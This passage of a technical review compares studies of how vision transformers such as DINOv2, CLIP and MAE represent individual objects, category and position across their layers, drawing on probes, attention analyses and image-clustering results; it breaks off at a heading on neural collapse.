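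Li and colleagues designed their same-object probes to decide between rival accounts of how a network might represent objects. As described earlier, the quadratic probe outperformed the linear, class and identity probes. This fits an account in which DINOv2-Large relates patches in pairs instead of giving each one a category or object label. The full quadratic probe also beat the diagonal version, which suggests that the signal is spread across many dimensions of the vector rather than confined to particular ones.

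The last comparison is not decisive, because the full probe could score higher simply by being more flexible. It has about half a million independent weights, while the diagonal probe has 1,024. The result also does not show that the signal fills the whole space. The diagonal probe would miss much of a signal that lay along only a few directions if each direction mixed many of the 1,024 numbers.

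At layer 18, the quadratic probe could distinguish individual animals even in a photograph of overlapping deer. It also joined regions of the same deer that another object had separated. This is only one example, but joining separated regions takes more than linking neighbouring patches.

Li and colleagues then applied the quadratic probe to seven networks. The column for errors removed uses the formula and the 72.6% baseline given earlier:

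| Network | Best accuracy | Errors removed | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-Large | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-Large | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

They suggest, but did not test, that DINO's training rewards features that stay the same across different crops of one object, and that a caption such as "the red car" gives CLIP a label that ties the car's patches together. The comparison may also favour DINOv2, because CLIP had less context for each patch. To give every network the same patch grid, they cut each image into several smaller crops for CLIP, while DINOv2 processed the whole image at once.

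Every DINOv2 network reached its best accuracy in the last quarter of its layers, and the smallest peaked at the last layer. The supervised network peaked earlier, but its accuracy and CLIP's stayed fairly level across layers, so the exact position of their peaks means little. These results do not support the simple account that objects appear in the middle of a network and categories at the end.

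The picture with the red cars fits the simple story better. In early layers, the probe's scores followed surface likeness, so red patches from the cars and the boat were grouped together. Towards the middle, the scores increasingly distinguished individual cars, and later layers began to group all the red cars. In a simpler version with two identical cars and a boat, pairs of patches from different objects scored close to 0 until about layer 12 of 24.

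The two results can both be true because they measure different things. Accuracy on ADE20K is an average over all kinds of pairs, many of which probably combine objects of different categories, such as a car and a tree. If one layer separates cars from trees better than the layer before it, this average can rise even if the layer is worse at separating two identical cars. Same-object judgements are most accurate overall at the late peak, but the network may distinguish individuals of one category best at a different layer.

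### Why MAE's results conflict

MAE's best accuracy, 76.3%, is below the 77.16% that Li and colleagues got from a single threshold on distance. They conclude that networks learn to group patches by object only from certain kinds of training. Yet MAE scored highest of the seven networks in the blob experiment, at 99.0%.

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) also got a different ranking in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*. They put two dots on each photograph and asked 72 students whether both lay on the same object. They matched the distance between the dots across same-object and different-object pairs, so that distance could not be used to guess the answer. The students were right 90% of the time. To test the networks, the researchers trained a small neural network to make the same judgement from the last-layer vectors of the two dotted patches, using about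 30,000 examples. On 1,020 new pairs, where guessing would score 50%, it was right 91.9% of the time for DINOv3, 89.0% for DINOv2, 80.7% for MAE, and only 72.2% and 70.6% for two supervised transformers.

MAE thus beat the supervised networks here, while Li and colleagues found the opposite. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Adeli and colleagues tested only the last layer, while Li and colleagues reported the best layer of each network.
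- The networks had different sizes, and the supervised ones came from different training procedures.
- Only the two-dot test balanced distance.
- The small neural network could combine two patch vectors in ways that a quadratic probe can't.

Unlike the objects in both sets of photographs, each blob has a single colour and a clear outline. Training MAE to fill in missing pixels may prepare it for the blob task without teaching it that a tyre and a door belong together. Whatever the explanation, MAE evidently encodes some information about objects, and its low score on ADE20K is weak evidence that reconstruction training prevents a network from learning such information.

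Adeli and colleagues fine-tuned four supervised networks, two of them transformers, to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches while still classifying images. The networks' accuracy on the two-dot test rose by about 8 to 18 points, so their earlier poor results do not seem to be a fixed limit of their design either. A network can learn to classify images and group patches by object at the same time, but training on labels for whole images may do little to encourage the grouping.

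They also measured cosine similarity between the patch under the central dot and every other patch in the image. In DINOv3, this similarity matched the object's outline better with each layer, through the last of its 12. The rest of the image again includes background and objects of other categories, so the improvement may not come from telling similar individuals apart.

### Separating what a patch shows from what it belongs to

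To study the same-object signal on its own, Li and colleagues assume that each patch's residual state is the sum of two parts:

$$h_i = f_i + b_i$$

The feature part $f_i$ describes what the patch shows, such as shiny red metal below the edge of a window. The binding part $b_i$ records which other patches it belongs with. If cars A and B are identical, matching patches show the same thing, so subtracting one from the other should nearly cancel the feature parts:

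$$h_{A,i} - h_{B,i} \approx b_{A,i} - b_{B,i}$$

Only position can create this remaining difference. Without position information, the patches' surroundings would not help. If a lamp post stands beside car A, the network could detect the post but not which car it is next to.

Position makes it possible to tell similar objects apart, but it isn't enough to determine which patches form an object. When two cars are parked bumper to bumper, the front of one may be closer to the back of the other than to its own rear tyre. The network has to combine position with other cues, such as continuous outlines, to determine which car a patch belongs to.

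Li and colleagues tried the subtraction on an image with four identical cars, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They subtracted the patches of car A from the matching patches of B, C and D, and plotted the differences along their three main directions of variation. The differences formed three separate clusters, one each for B, C and D. They conclude that a few directions are enough to represent the binding signal.

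A network that recorded only the position of each patch could produce much the same plot. If car B is ten columns to the right of car A, every patch of B is ten columns from its match in A, so the differences between matching patches would all be the same and form a tight cluster. Because the method assigns all effects of position to the binding part, this test can't distinguish "belongs to car B" from "lies further to the right". *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) instead divides patch vectors into position and content, and examines how each contributes to attention. Applying that division to the four cars could help show how much of the binding signal is more than location.

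Ordinary photographs rarely contain identical patches to subtract, so for these Li and colleagues use the trained quadratic probe and define the binding part as the patch's vector multiplied by the probe's matrix $W$. The result contains whatever helps the probe on ADE20K, which may include category and location as well as object membership. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a clean split into two parts is a simplification.

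### Does the network use the signal?

If the network uses the binding signal, patches might attend more to other patches of the same object. Li and colleagues compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next, using the image with two identical cars and a boat. They report correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in the middle layers, which means the scores account for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. A weak relation is unsurprising, since attention has many other functions. Even this relation might come from distance, because many heads attend mainly to nearby patches.

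The shuffling and averaging tests mentioned earlier are more direct. Li and colleagues ran them at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, using human-drawn outlines to average the binding parts over each object. After each change, they trained new linear classifiers to outline either categories (semantic segmentation) or individual objects (instance segmentation). The scores measure how far the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, as a percentage of the area that the two cover together:

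| Change at layer 18 | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 |
| Half of the binding parts shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 |
| All binding parts shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 |

Full shuffling reduced the instance score by about 20% and the semantic score by about 11%. Disrupting a signal that marks individual objects should hurt the instance score more, since identifying which areas are "car" doesn't require separating one car from the next. But the drop in the semantic score suggests that shuffling also disturbed category information.

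The gains from the true signal are harder to credit to the network, because giving all patches of an object the same binding part adds the human-drawn outline to the activations and so gives the new classifier part of the answer. Even then, the instance score rose by less than two points, and full replacement slightly lowered the semantic score.

Because the classifiers were new, these scores show what someone could extract from the altered activations, not what DINOv2 itself does with them. For a more direct test, Li and colleagues measured the main part of DINOv2's training loss, which is lower when different crops of an image produce similar outputs. Full shuffling raised it from 0.6182 to 0.6749, so the network's own output does depend on the directions that the probe uses. Without a random control, it is unclear whether those directions matter more than others. They may also carry information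 about category and position, so the result does not settle the question of causation, which Li and colleagues leave open.

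## Whether later layers merge separate objects of the same category

The car scene suggests that a network can distinguish individual objects in its middle layers and then stop distinguishing them as it groups by category. If this were true in general, a late layer would represent "a car" but not which car. Two later studies tested many ordinary photographs and got different results from the car scene. Singal found that a same-object probe confused objects of the same category most in the middle layers of DINOv2 and the early layers of DINOv3, rather than in the final layers. *Objects as Addresses* found attention heads in late layers that distinguish objects of the same category.

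### The identical cars, layer by layer

Li and colleagues measured this merging in their simpler image, which shows two identical red cars and a boat. They plotted the distribution of the probe's scores for each kind of patch pair at each layer of DINOv2-Large. When both patches came from one object, the scores were around 0.5 in early layers and moved towards 1 with depth, although some stayed near 0 even in late layers. When one patch came from each car, the scores stayed near 0 before layer 12 and then rose gradually. By the final layer they had a strong peak at 1, so the probe confidently assigned patches of different cars to the same object. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the network learns to join the parts of one car and, in doing so, loses the distinction between the two cars.

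This result comes from one network and a few constructed images. The distributions look smooth because each image supplies many thousands of patch pairs, but all the pairs from an image come from the same scene, with the same cars at the same distance from each other. The experiment shows that this kind of merging can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues link the merging to the jump in position error at layer 21. On their account, the network uses position information to distinguish the cars, then discards that information and uses the freed capacity to represent category. But the scores for pairs from different cars start to rise soon after layer 12, so losing position information at layer 21 could not have started the merging, though it could have helped complete it.

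### How much position survives

Other measurements also show that late layers lose exact positions but keep a rough location. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* trained linear probes to identify the exact grid position of each patch. The probes were almost always right in early layers of DINOv2-Base and right about 20% of the time in the deepest layers. Random guessing among the 256 positions would be right 0.4% of the time, so even the late layers held a good deal of information about position.

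Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, examined the form of that information, also in DINOv2-Base. Exact positions were easy to decode up to layer 8 of 12, and then accuracy fell sharply. Over the same layers, the code for position shrank from many dimensions to a two-dimensional plane. Early layers have something close to a separate marker for each place in the grid, while the last layers have two continuous coordinates, one horizontal and one vertical.

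Two coordinates can be quite accurate and still give poor results on the exact-position test. Suppose a probe's estimates on a 16 by 16 grid are typically off by one patch in each direction (independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1). Rounded to the nearest patch, the estimate would be exactly right only about 15% of the time. But the coordinates across a row of 16 patches have a variance of 21.25, so the estimates would still explain

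$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{21.25} \approx 0.95$$

of the variation in position. An error of one patch hardly matters for telling apart two cars whose centres are ten patches apart.

In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this coarser kind of position. They used microscope images of materials, which look much the same everywhere, so that a patch's content would not reveal its location. On each image they fitted a linear probe to about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest. The probe explained 86% of the variation in coordinates from the output of DINOv2 Small and 76% from the output of DINOv2 Base. Individual dimensions of DINOv2's vectors became less related to position in deeper layers, but a probe that used all the dimensions did about equally well at every layer.

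In DINOv3, the link between individual dimensions and position grew stronger with depth, and the probe explained 97% of the variation at the output. DINOv2 adds a position embedding once, at the start, whereas DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, which supplies position information in every layer by rotating the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the patch's position.

These figures may overstate how clearly late layers represent position in everyday photographs. The scores for DINOv2 fell to 70% and 57% on pictures of ordinary textures, where Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest the position signal mixes more with real content. They also tested smaller networks than the one Li and colleagues used. Even so, the sharp rise in error at layer 21 of DINOv2-Large is only weak evidence that the network has lost all information about where its patches are.

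Fel and colleagues also show why a plot of a late layer could hide this information. When they ranked the directions in which the patches of a single image vary most, position lined up with roughly the third to fifth rather than the first, so it was present but was not the main source of variation.

### How distance and category affect the probe

Singal's study moves from constructed scenes to photographs from ADE20K and asks what the same-object probe responds to. Singal first took pairs of patches from one object and measured how often the probe linked them at different distances. Within each range of object sizes, the rate fell with distance and then levelled off, following this curve:

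$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the patches, in patch widths. The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast the rate falls. Each time $d$ grows by $\lambda$, the first term shrinks to 37% of its previous value. The constant $c$ is the rate that remains however far apart the patches are.

In an early layer of DINOv3, for medium-sized objects (32 to 64 patches), the probe linked 74% of pairs less than 3 patches apart, 60% of those 6 to 10 patches apart, and 54% of those more than 22 patches apart. On COCO, the fitted values for DINOv3 were $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$, and CLIP gave a similar curve. The probe does worse on large objects because they contain more pairs of distant patches. Its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

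Singal acknowledges that some decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches of almost any image have similar features. Closeness cannot explain the constant $c$, however. Singal attributes it to category, since the two ends of a long bus are far apart but both look like parts of a bus. If that is right, the probe should also tend to link patches from two different buses.

To test this, Singal measured how often the probe correctly rejected pairs from different objects. It did so less often when the two objects shared a category. The difference, which Singal calls the same-class gap, was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3 at the layers where it was largest. It hardly changed when Singal compared pairs at similar distances (12.6 points) or objects of similar size (13.1 points). A threshold on cosine similarity gave a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3,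 so raw similarity accounts for less than half the effect.

The gap did not grow steadily towards the output. The figures after the ± signs give the spread over three training runs of the probe:

| Relative depth | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in DINOv2-Large (points) | 6.7 ± 2.5 | 13.5 ± 0.5 | 6.8 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 2.1 |
| Gap in DINOv3-Large (points) | 12.5 ± 2.1 | 6.4 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 2.1 |

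This seems to contradict the car scene. Both studies examined DINOv2-Large with a quadratic probe trained on ADE20K. Li and colleagues found the strongest merging at the final layer, where Singal found the smallest gap. The gap was largest at about the depth where the two cars were still separate.

Singal calls the depth results exploratory and draws no causal conclusion from them. The results cover four of 24 layers, so the true peaks may lie elsewhere, and the exponential curve fits poorly at the middle layers. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in its position encoding and feed-forward blocks, and it adds register tokens (extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch). Comparing the two networks can't show which of these changes, if any, moved the peak.

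$c$ and the gap may also measure different things. Between the first two depths in DINOv2, $c$ barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.50, while the gap doubled. Singal notes that both tend to be high in the same parts of the network, but calls this pattern illustrative because there are only four points per network.

The gap also doesn't show on its own how often a probe merges objects of the same category, because it is a difference between two rates. If a probe rejects 95% of pairs from different categories, a gap of 13.5 points means that it rejects 81.5% of pairs from the same category, so it still separates most individuals. A probe with rates of 70% and 66% has a gap of only 4 points but wrongly joins a third of the same-category pairs. A small gap at the last layer can therefore occur alongside a lot of merging, provided the probe also makes more mistakes between categories.

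### Where the patches of one object read

*Objects as Addresses* used the strictest test of the three, in which both patches always lie on objects of one category and distance gives no clue. Its researchers did not train a probe. They took quantities that a network already computes, including queries, keys, values and attention weights, and checked how well each one separated individuals. They chose the best layer and head for each quantity on 102 images from Pascal VOC, another set of outlined photographs, and then scored those choices on 101 new ones. All eight networks have 12 layers, and an AUC of 0.5 is guessing:

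| Network | Residual state | Values | Best query, key or attention measure | Layer of best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | .593 | .598 | .644 | 7 |
| DINOv2 | .563 | .636 | .795 | 10 |
| DINOv2 with registers | .584 | .605 | .791 | 11 |
| DINOv3 | .605 | .596 | .810 | 10 |
| MAE | .621 | .700 | .812 | 12 |
| CLIP | .627 | .648 | .779 | 9 |
| SigLIP (trained on captions, like CLIP) | .550 | .581 | .737 | 9 |
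| Supervised | .596 | .598 | .648 | 11 |

On 1,414 COCO images, using the same layers and heads, the best measures scored between .623 and .765, again above the values and residual states in every network. Searching 144 heads gives more chances to find a good score than searching 12 layers, but this can't explain the whole advantage, because the values also came from 144 heads.

The residual column gives the score at each network's best layer. In DINOv2, cosine similarity did not separate individuals much better than chance even at that layer. Under this test, differences between individuals did not dominate overall similarity at any layer, so the residual states had no early organisation by individual to lose near the top.

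To find out what the best heads were doing, the researchers looked at where each patch directs its attention. They summarised this as the patch's attention address, the average position of everything it attends to:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$, and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$, rescaled so that the weights on image patches sum to 1. If a patch gives half its attention to row 3, column 2, 30% to row 4, column 3, and the rest to row 3, column 4, its address is row 3.3, column 2.7. Because the address is an average over all the patch's attention, it need not be the centre of an object or even a place that receives much attention.

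In DINOv2's best head, patches of one individual tended to have nearby addresses. The researchers compared patches of different body parts, such as a head and a torso, in photographs of several people. Classifying pairs as one person or two by the distance between their addresses gave an AUC of .935, compared with .651 for cosine similarity between residual states. One person's head and torso look different, but their patches read from a similar region.

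Nearby patches might share an address simply because each attends to its own surroundings. To test this, the researchers replaced the real attention with a pattern that depended only on distance, and the AUC on the held-out images fell from .870 to .518. With attention patterns taken from another photograph, the AUC was .523. The addresses therefore depend on the objects in the current picture.

They then repeated a version of the identical-car test with pixel-identical copies of a zebra on natural backgrounds. Across all nine combinations of three zebras and three backgrounds, each copy had its own address at layer 10 of both DINOv2 and DINOv3. In DINOv2, moving one copy shifted its address by an average of 4.68 patches, while the stationary copy's address shifted by 0.98. Like the car test, this is a small test on constructed images, but it gives the opposite result at a late layer.

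### How a query selects a region

An address describes where attention lands but not how the head sends it there. The researchers' explanation starts with the keys. They averaged the keys at each grid position over many images, which left mainly the part that depends on place. A quadratic function of row and column captured 91% of the variation in these average keys. Each query can therefore give every location a score based on its place alone:

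$$\text{score}(r,c) = w_1 c + w_2 c^2 + w_3 r + w_4 r^2 + w_5 rc$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the row and column, measured from the middle of the image. The five coefficients $w_1$ to $w_5$ come from the patch's query, and *Objects as Addresses* calls them the patch's spatial request.

The squared terms allow the score to peak inside the image, whereas a function without them could only direct attention towards an edge. In the middle row of patches, where $r = 0$, the score is $w_1 c + w_2 c^2$. With $w_2 = -1$, it is highest at $c = 1$, to the right of the middle, when $w_1 = 2$, and at $c = -1$, to the left, when $w_1 = -2$. If the right-hand zebra's patches all have $w_1 = 2$ and the left-hand zebra's all have $w_1 = -2$, each animal's patches attend to their own region, whatever they look like.

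In DINOv2, the centre of the region requested in this way explained 62% of the variation in the actual addresses, without any fitting. The remaining variation depends on image content that the formula leaves out. In an untrained network, the same calculation separated individuals hardly better than chance, so the architecture alone does not explain the effect.

The swap experiment mentioned earlier tested whether the request controls attention. In each of 215 photographs, the researchers took a patch on person A and gave its query the spatial request of a patch on person B. They changed only this one query, in one head of layer 10. The table shows attention to person B minus attention to person A, so −1 means that the patch attends only to A and +1 only to B:

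| Head | Before | After the swap | After random edits of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited head, layer 10 | −0.504 | +0.222 | −0.493 |
| Later head, layer 11 | −0.361 | −0.251 | −0.360 |
| Later head, layer 12 | −0.280 | −0.242 | −0.280 |

Smaller versions of the edit shifted attention less. The same swap reversed the chosen head's preference in six of the seven other networks. It failed to do so in the supervised network, where a different head responded.

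The later heads still favoured A, which makes sense because the patch's own residual state entered layer 10 unaltered and was still available to later layers. This suggests that the network's record of which object is which does not depend on a single head.

Finally, the researchers grouped all the patches of an image by their spatial requests using mean-shift clustering, which repeatedly moves each vector to the average of its neighbours until the vectors settle into groups. They scored the groups against the true objects, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random groups. On 1,587 COCO images with repeated objects, grouping by requests scored .615, while grouping by DINOv2's final-layer vectors scored .289. Grouping by patch coordinates alone scored .325, so grouping by requests does more than divide the image into regions.

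The comparison changes both the layer and the vector size, since the requests come from layer 10 and use only five numbers per patch, while the final-layer vectors have 768. It therefore can't show how much the distinction between individual objects weakens between layer 10 and the output. The score also covers only patches that people labeled as part of an object. When the researchers measured complete outlines, the advantage was smaller (.429 against .317) because background patches formed their own groups.

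### Why a layer can merge objects and still distinguish them

A patch's query is its normalised residual state multiplied by a fixed matrix, and its spatial request is that query multiplied by another fixed matrix. Neither step uses information from any other patch. So if requests at layer 10 separate individual objects, the residual state entering that layer must already contain the information that distinguishes them, even though cosine similarity between residual states barely shows it.

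A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a late layer gives a patch on car A the vector $(10, +1)$ and the matching patch on car B the vector $(10, -1)$. The first number stands for "car" and the second for which car. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

The patches are almost the same by this measure, but the sign of the second number always separates them. A query matrix that keeps only the second number turns them into +1 and −1, which have a cosine similarity of −1.

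The example also shows how category can take over without any loss of information. If an earlier layer had the vectors $(2, +1)$ and $(2, -1)$, their similarity would be 3/5, or 0.6. Because each layer adds to the residual state, later layers could raise the first number from 2 to 10 and leave the second alone. Similarity would rise from 0.6 to 0.98, although the difference between the cars had not changed. (In a real network other signals also vary, and a difference that stays small can become hard to read among them.)

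Li and colleagues used a quadratic probe rather than cosine similarity. The probe can learn to ignore the first number in each vector and multiply only the second numbers, so it could have separated these two vectors. Whether it learns to do so depends on its training pairs. *Objects as Addresses* reconstructed Li and colleagues' sampling and found that only 1.0% of pairs came from two different objects of the same category. A probe that perfectly judged whether two patches share a category would be right on the other 99%, so it would gain very little from learning to separate individual objects.

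The sizes of the numbers strengthen this effect. Suppose patches of the boat have −10 as their first number. Multiplying the first numbers gives +100 for any two car patches and −100 for a car patch and a boat patch, so a weight of 0.05 is enough for confident scores of 5 and −5. Multiplying the second numbers gives only +1 or −1, so equally confident scores would take a weight of 5. Li and colleagues' training penalises large weights, which favours the category signal. A probe that relied on that signal would give two patches from different cars a final score of about 0.99, much as the probe did at the top of DINOv2-Large.

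Even with this explanation, the car result still reflects a real change across layers, because probes trained in the same way did separate the cars in the middle layers. Most plausibly, category became more prominent with depth and individual differences became harder to pick out. The result gives much less support to the stronger claim that those differences had disappeared.

*Objects as Addresses* reports some evidence from DINOv2-Large itself. The head that best separated individuals in that network was in layer 22 of 24, after the layer where Li and colleagues found the jump in position error. Its spatial requests distinguished different people with an AUC of .955 in the body-part test, so the residual state entering layer 22 still distinguishes individuals in ordinary photographs. However, people differ in appearance as well as position, and the researchers used identical zebras only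 with the smaller Base networks. Applying the layer-22 head to the picture of the two cars would test the explanation more directly.

Coarse position probably makes this late separation possible. Identical zebras differ only in where they are, and a spatial request needs only approximate rows and columns, which DINOv2's late layers preserve. These layers can therefore lose exact positions and still keep identical objects separate.

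The disagreement between Li and colleagues and Singal about depth is harder to settle. Identical cars may be much harder to tell apart than the usual pair of same-category objects in ADE20K, and the gap can be small even when merging is frequent, as the example with rates of 70% and 66% shows. But neither point explains why Singal's gap peaks where it does. To find out, someone would have to publish the rejection rate for each kind of pair at every layer, on one set of images.

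There is less evidence about the last layer, because attention heads read the states that enter their layer and no head reads the final output. Huang and colleagues tested the final layer of DINOv2-Large on pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Specifying which of the 64 possible combinations of colour and shape appeared in a picture took 39.9 bits on average. A probe that read all the final patch vectors recovered 36.8 of those bits, or 92.2%, while the best probe on the summary token recovered 48.5%. The final patches therefore kept a red square distinct from a blue one. No combination appeared twice in a picture, so the experiment does not show what happens to exact duplicates. Huang and colleagues also warn that the network's later processing may not be able to access information that a probe can decode.

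Training may determine how much later layers merge separate objects. In the supervised network that *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* examined, the average position signal collapsed from a sheet to nearly a line by layer 5, while DINOv2 kept the sheet throughout. Pawlowsky and colleagues could explain only 7% of the variation in coordinates from a supervised network's output. In *Objects as Addresses*, no head stood out in the supervised network, and its requests grouped repeated objects slightly worse than its final-layer vectors did (.233 versus .252). These results fit a network that stops distinguishing individual objects because its training rewards only a label for the whole image.

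CLIP's best head separated individual objects with an AUC of .779, even though the model's output explained only 12% of the variation in coordinates. That head is in layer 9 of 12, so CLIP may lose most of its position information only in the last few layers, after using it to separate objects.

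## How whole images gather into classes with depth

The studies described so far compared patches within one image. Other studies represent each image as a single vector at every layer and examine which other images have the closest vectors. Here an instance is a whole photograph, and a category is usually a training label, such as a breed of dog. These comparisons show how a network arranges a large collection of images and how that arrangement depends on the training task, but they cannot show whether the network has merged two objects within one image.

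### From green lawns to dog breeds

Mahaut and Baroni compared four networks. Two of them, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, learned to classify labelled photographs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which has no attention and builds each feature from a small neighbourhood of the layer below. DINOv2 learned without labels, and iGPT learned to predict each pixel from the pixels before it.

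In the second layer, the neighbours of their dog photograph shared a green background. In the middle layers, the neighbours were four-legged mammals, often in the same position as the original dog. In the second-to-last layer of ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, all the neighbours were dogs, many of them of the same breed, and their positions varied more. iGPT's neighbours at that depth had no clear subject in common.

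To check this on more images, Mahaut and Baroni used ManyNames, a collection in which several people named the object in each photograph. They took 50 photographs and compared each one's names with those of each of its ten nearest neighbours, dividing the number of names the two photographs shared by the number of different names they had between them. If people called one animal "dog" and "puppy" and another "dog" and "pet", the score would be 1/3. The average score rose with depth in ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. In iGPT it stayed low throughout and was highest in the middle layers.

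Fifty photographs is a small sample, but a larger one gave a similar result. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, used 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes and measured the share of each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours that had the same label. In iGPT, this share rose to 0.35 around layer 20, then fell to about 0 at the output. iGPT was trained without labels, so it did not need them to group images by category. Mahaut and Baroni's explanation is that information about what an image shows helps to predict a pixel, but the prediction itself depends mostly on nearby pixels.

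The four networks also differed in how deep into their layers surface properties influenced neighbour lists. In ViT and ConvNeXt, far fewer neighbours shared edge density, colour warmth or texture in the late layers than in the early ones. In DINOv2 and iGPT the share stayed high, so DINOv2's late layers arranged images by both category and appearance. Information imbalance, a measure based on neighbour ranks, is consistent with this. DINOv2's late layer predicted neighbours in ViT better than the reverse, with an imbalance of 0.4 or less compared with about 0.6, so DINOv2 seems to keep distinctions that ViT drops. Its training probably contributes, because it has to match crops of the same image. But DINOv2 also has more than three times as many parameters as either classifier, and the comparison can't separate the effects of training and size.

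### Animals and artifacts, then single classes

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) followed 90,000 ImageNet photographs through ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional classifier. At layer 142, only 10% of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours shared its label, on average. Nine layers later, 72% did. Before this jump, it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of a photograph's neighbours. Just after layer 142, a single layer replaced almost half.

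They also looked for groups without using the labels, in these steps:

1. Estimate how densely images are packed around each image, from the distances to its nearest neighbours.
2. Treat an image as a peak if it lies in a denser spot than all its neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of an image in a denser spot.
3. Assign every other image to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
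4. Merge two peaks if the dip in density between them is small enough to be due to chance.

The groups changed as follows:

| Layer | Groups of images |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large groups, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One group |
| 97 | Two large groups, one mainly of animals and one mainly of artifacts (man-made things) |
| 142 | The same two groups, which hold 97% of the images |
| 145 | Smaller groups begin to split off, such as dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles |
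| 148 | Many more groups, some for a single class and some for similar classes |
| 152 | About one group per class |

By layer 34, the network had removed the division into light and dark, which is of little use for telling classes apart. Neighbour lists at this layer are hard to interpret because a few images appear in most of them. One image was a neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. These common neighbours were mostly simple pictures, such as a dot on a plain background, so finding one in a photograph's list reveals little about that photograph.

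At layer 97, the network had begun to separate animals from artifacts, but the two large groups were still mixed. Doimo and colleagues compared them with the true division using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and got 0.22. For two equal groups in which a share $p$ of the images is in the right group, the index is about $(2p-1)^2$, so roughly 73% of the images were probably in the right group.

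Within an image, the groups in a network tend to grow with depth, from patches that look alike to whole objects and then to kinds of object. Across images, the category groups in ResNet-152 narrowed with depth, from animals to dogs to a single breed. They stopped narrowing at about one group per class, the finest distinction in the training labels. The task does not reward the network for separating photographs of the same breed.

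The broad categories remained when the narrow ones appeared. Doimo and colleagues joined the final groups into a tree, starting with the pairs that had the shallowest dip in density between them. Similar breeds of dog joined first, and mammals lay on a different main branch from other animals. Broad groups also form before narrow ones during training. In Doimo's thesis, after one pass through the training data, 90% of an image's nearest neighbours at the output shared its broad category, animal or artifact. Groups for single classes took many more passes to form.

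### Sudden or gradual

Doimo's thesis repeated the analysis on other networks. In two older convolutional classifiers, AlexNet and VGG19, groups again appeared only near the output. In the summary token of a 24-layer vision transformer, by contrast, about 40% of the nearest neighbours already shared a label by layer 12, and the share rose to 75% at the end. General categories still came first. Soon after layer 7, two groups split off, one with 80% animals and the other with 90%, while about 40,000 images stayed in one large mixed group.

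This transformer's final layer also divided images slightly more finely than the labels do, with about 605 groups for 300 classes. More than 12,000 images were in small groups in which about 86% of the members came from one class, so several small groups can belong to the same class. This is only weak evidence that the network distinguishes kinds within a class, because the number of groups depends on how deep a dip has to be to count as a boundary between groups.

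Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, studied four 12-layer vision transformers by clustering vectors from patches rather than the summary token. In the supervised network, the clusters abruptly began to match the ImageNet classes between layers 9 and 10. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the change was smoother and largest around layers 6 and 7. By layer 11, related clusters, such as those for different dogs, were near each other in these three networks, but this pattern was much weaker in the supervised network. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that a classifier may push similar classes apart to avoid confusing them. But their method reduced each vector from 768 numbers to at most 50 before clustering, which distorted distances most in the supervised network's late layers. This distortion could partly explain the apparent lack of order there.

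Supervised transformers changed gradually in one study and suddenly in the other, but the studies used different networks and tokens, so neither result shows how supervised transformers behave in general. The layer at which classes form also depends on the data. When Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on easier datasets with only ten classes, neighbours began to share labels around layer 34 instead of layer 142.

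The choice of measure matters at least as much. Doimo trained linear probes to recognise the 300 classes, and in ResNet-152 their accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer. The probes could decode class long before it dominated the neighbour lists, so an abrupt change in those lists doesn't mean that class information first appeared in the last ten layers.

ConvNeXt is a possible exception to this steady rise. For some classes, the accuracy of Mahaut and Baroni's probes went up and down between adjacent layers. For one class, it reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers, and later returned to 100%. Each probe was tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation photographs, which number only 50 per class, so a few images can cause a large swing. However, the neighbour lists of 10,000 images also changed unevenly from layer to layer in ConvNeXt.

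### Neural collapse

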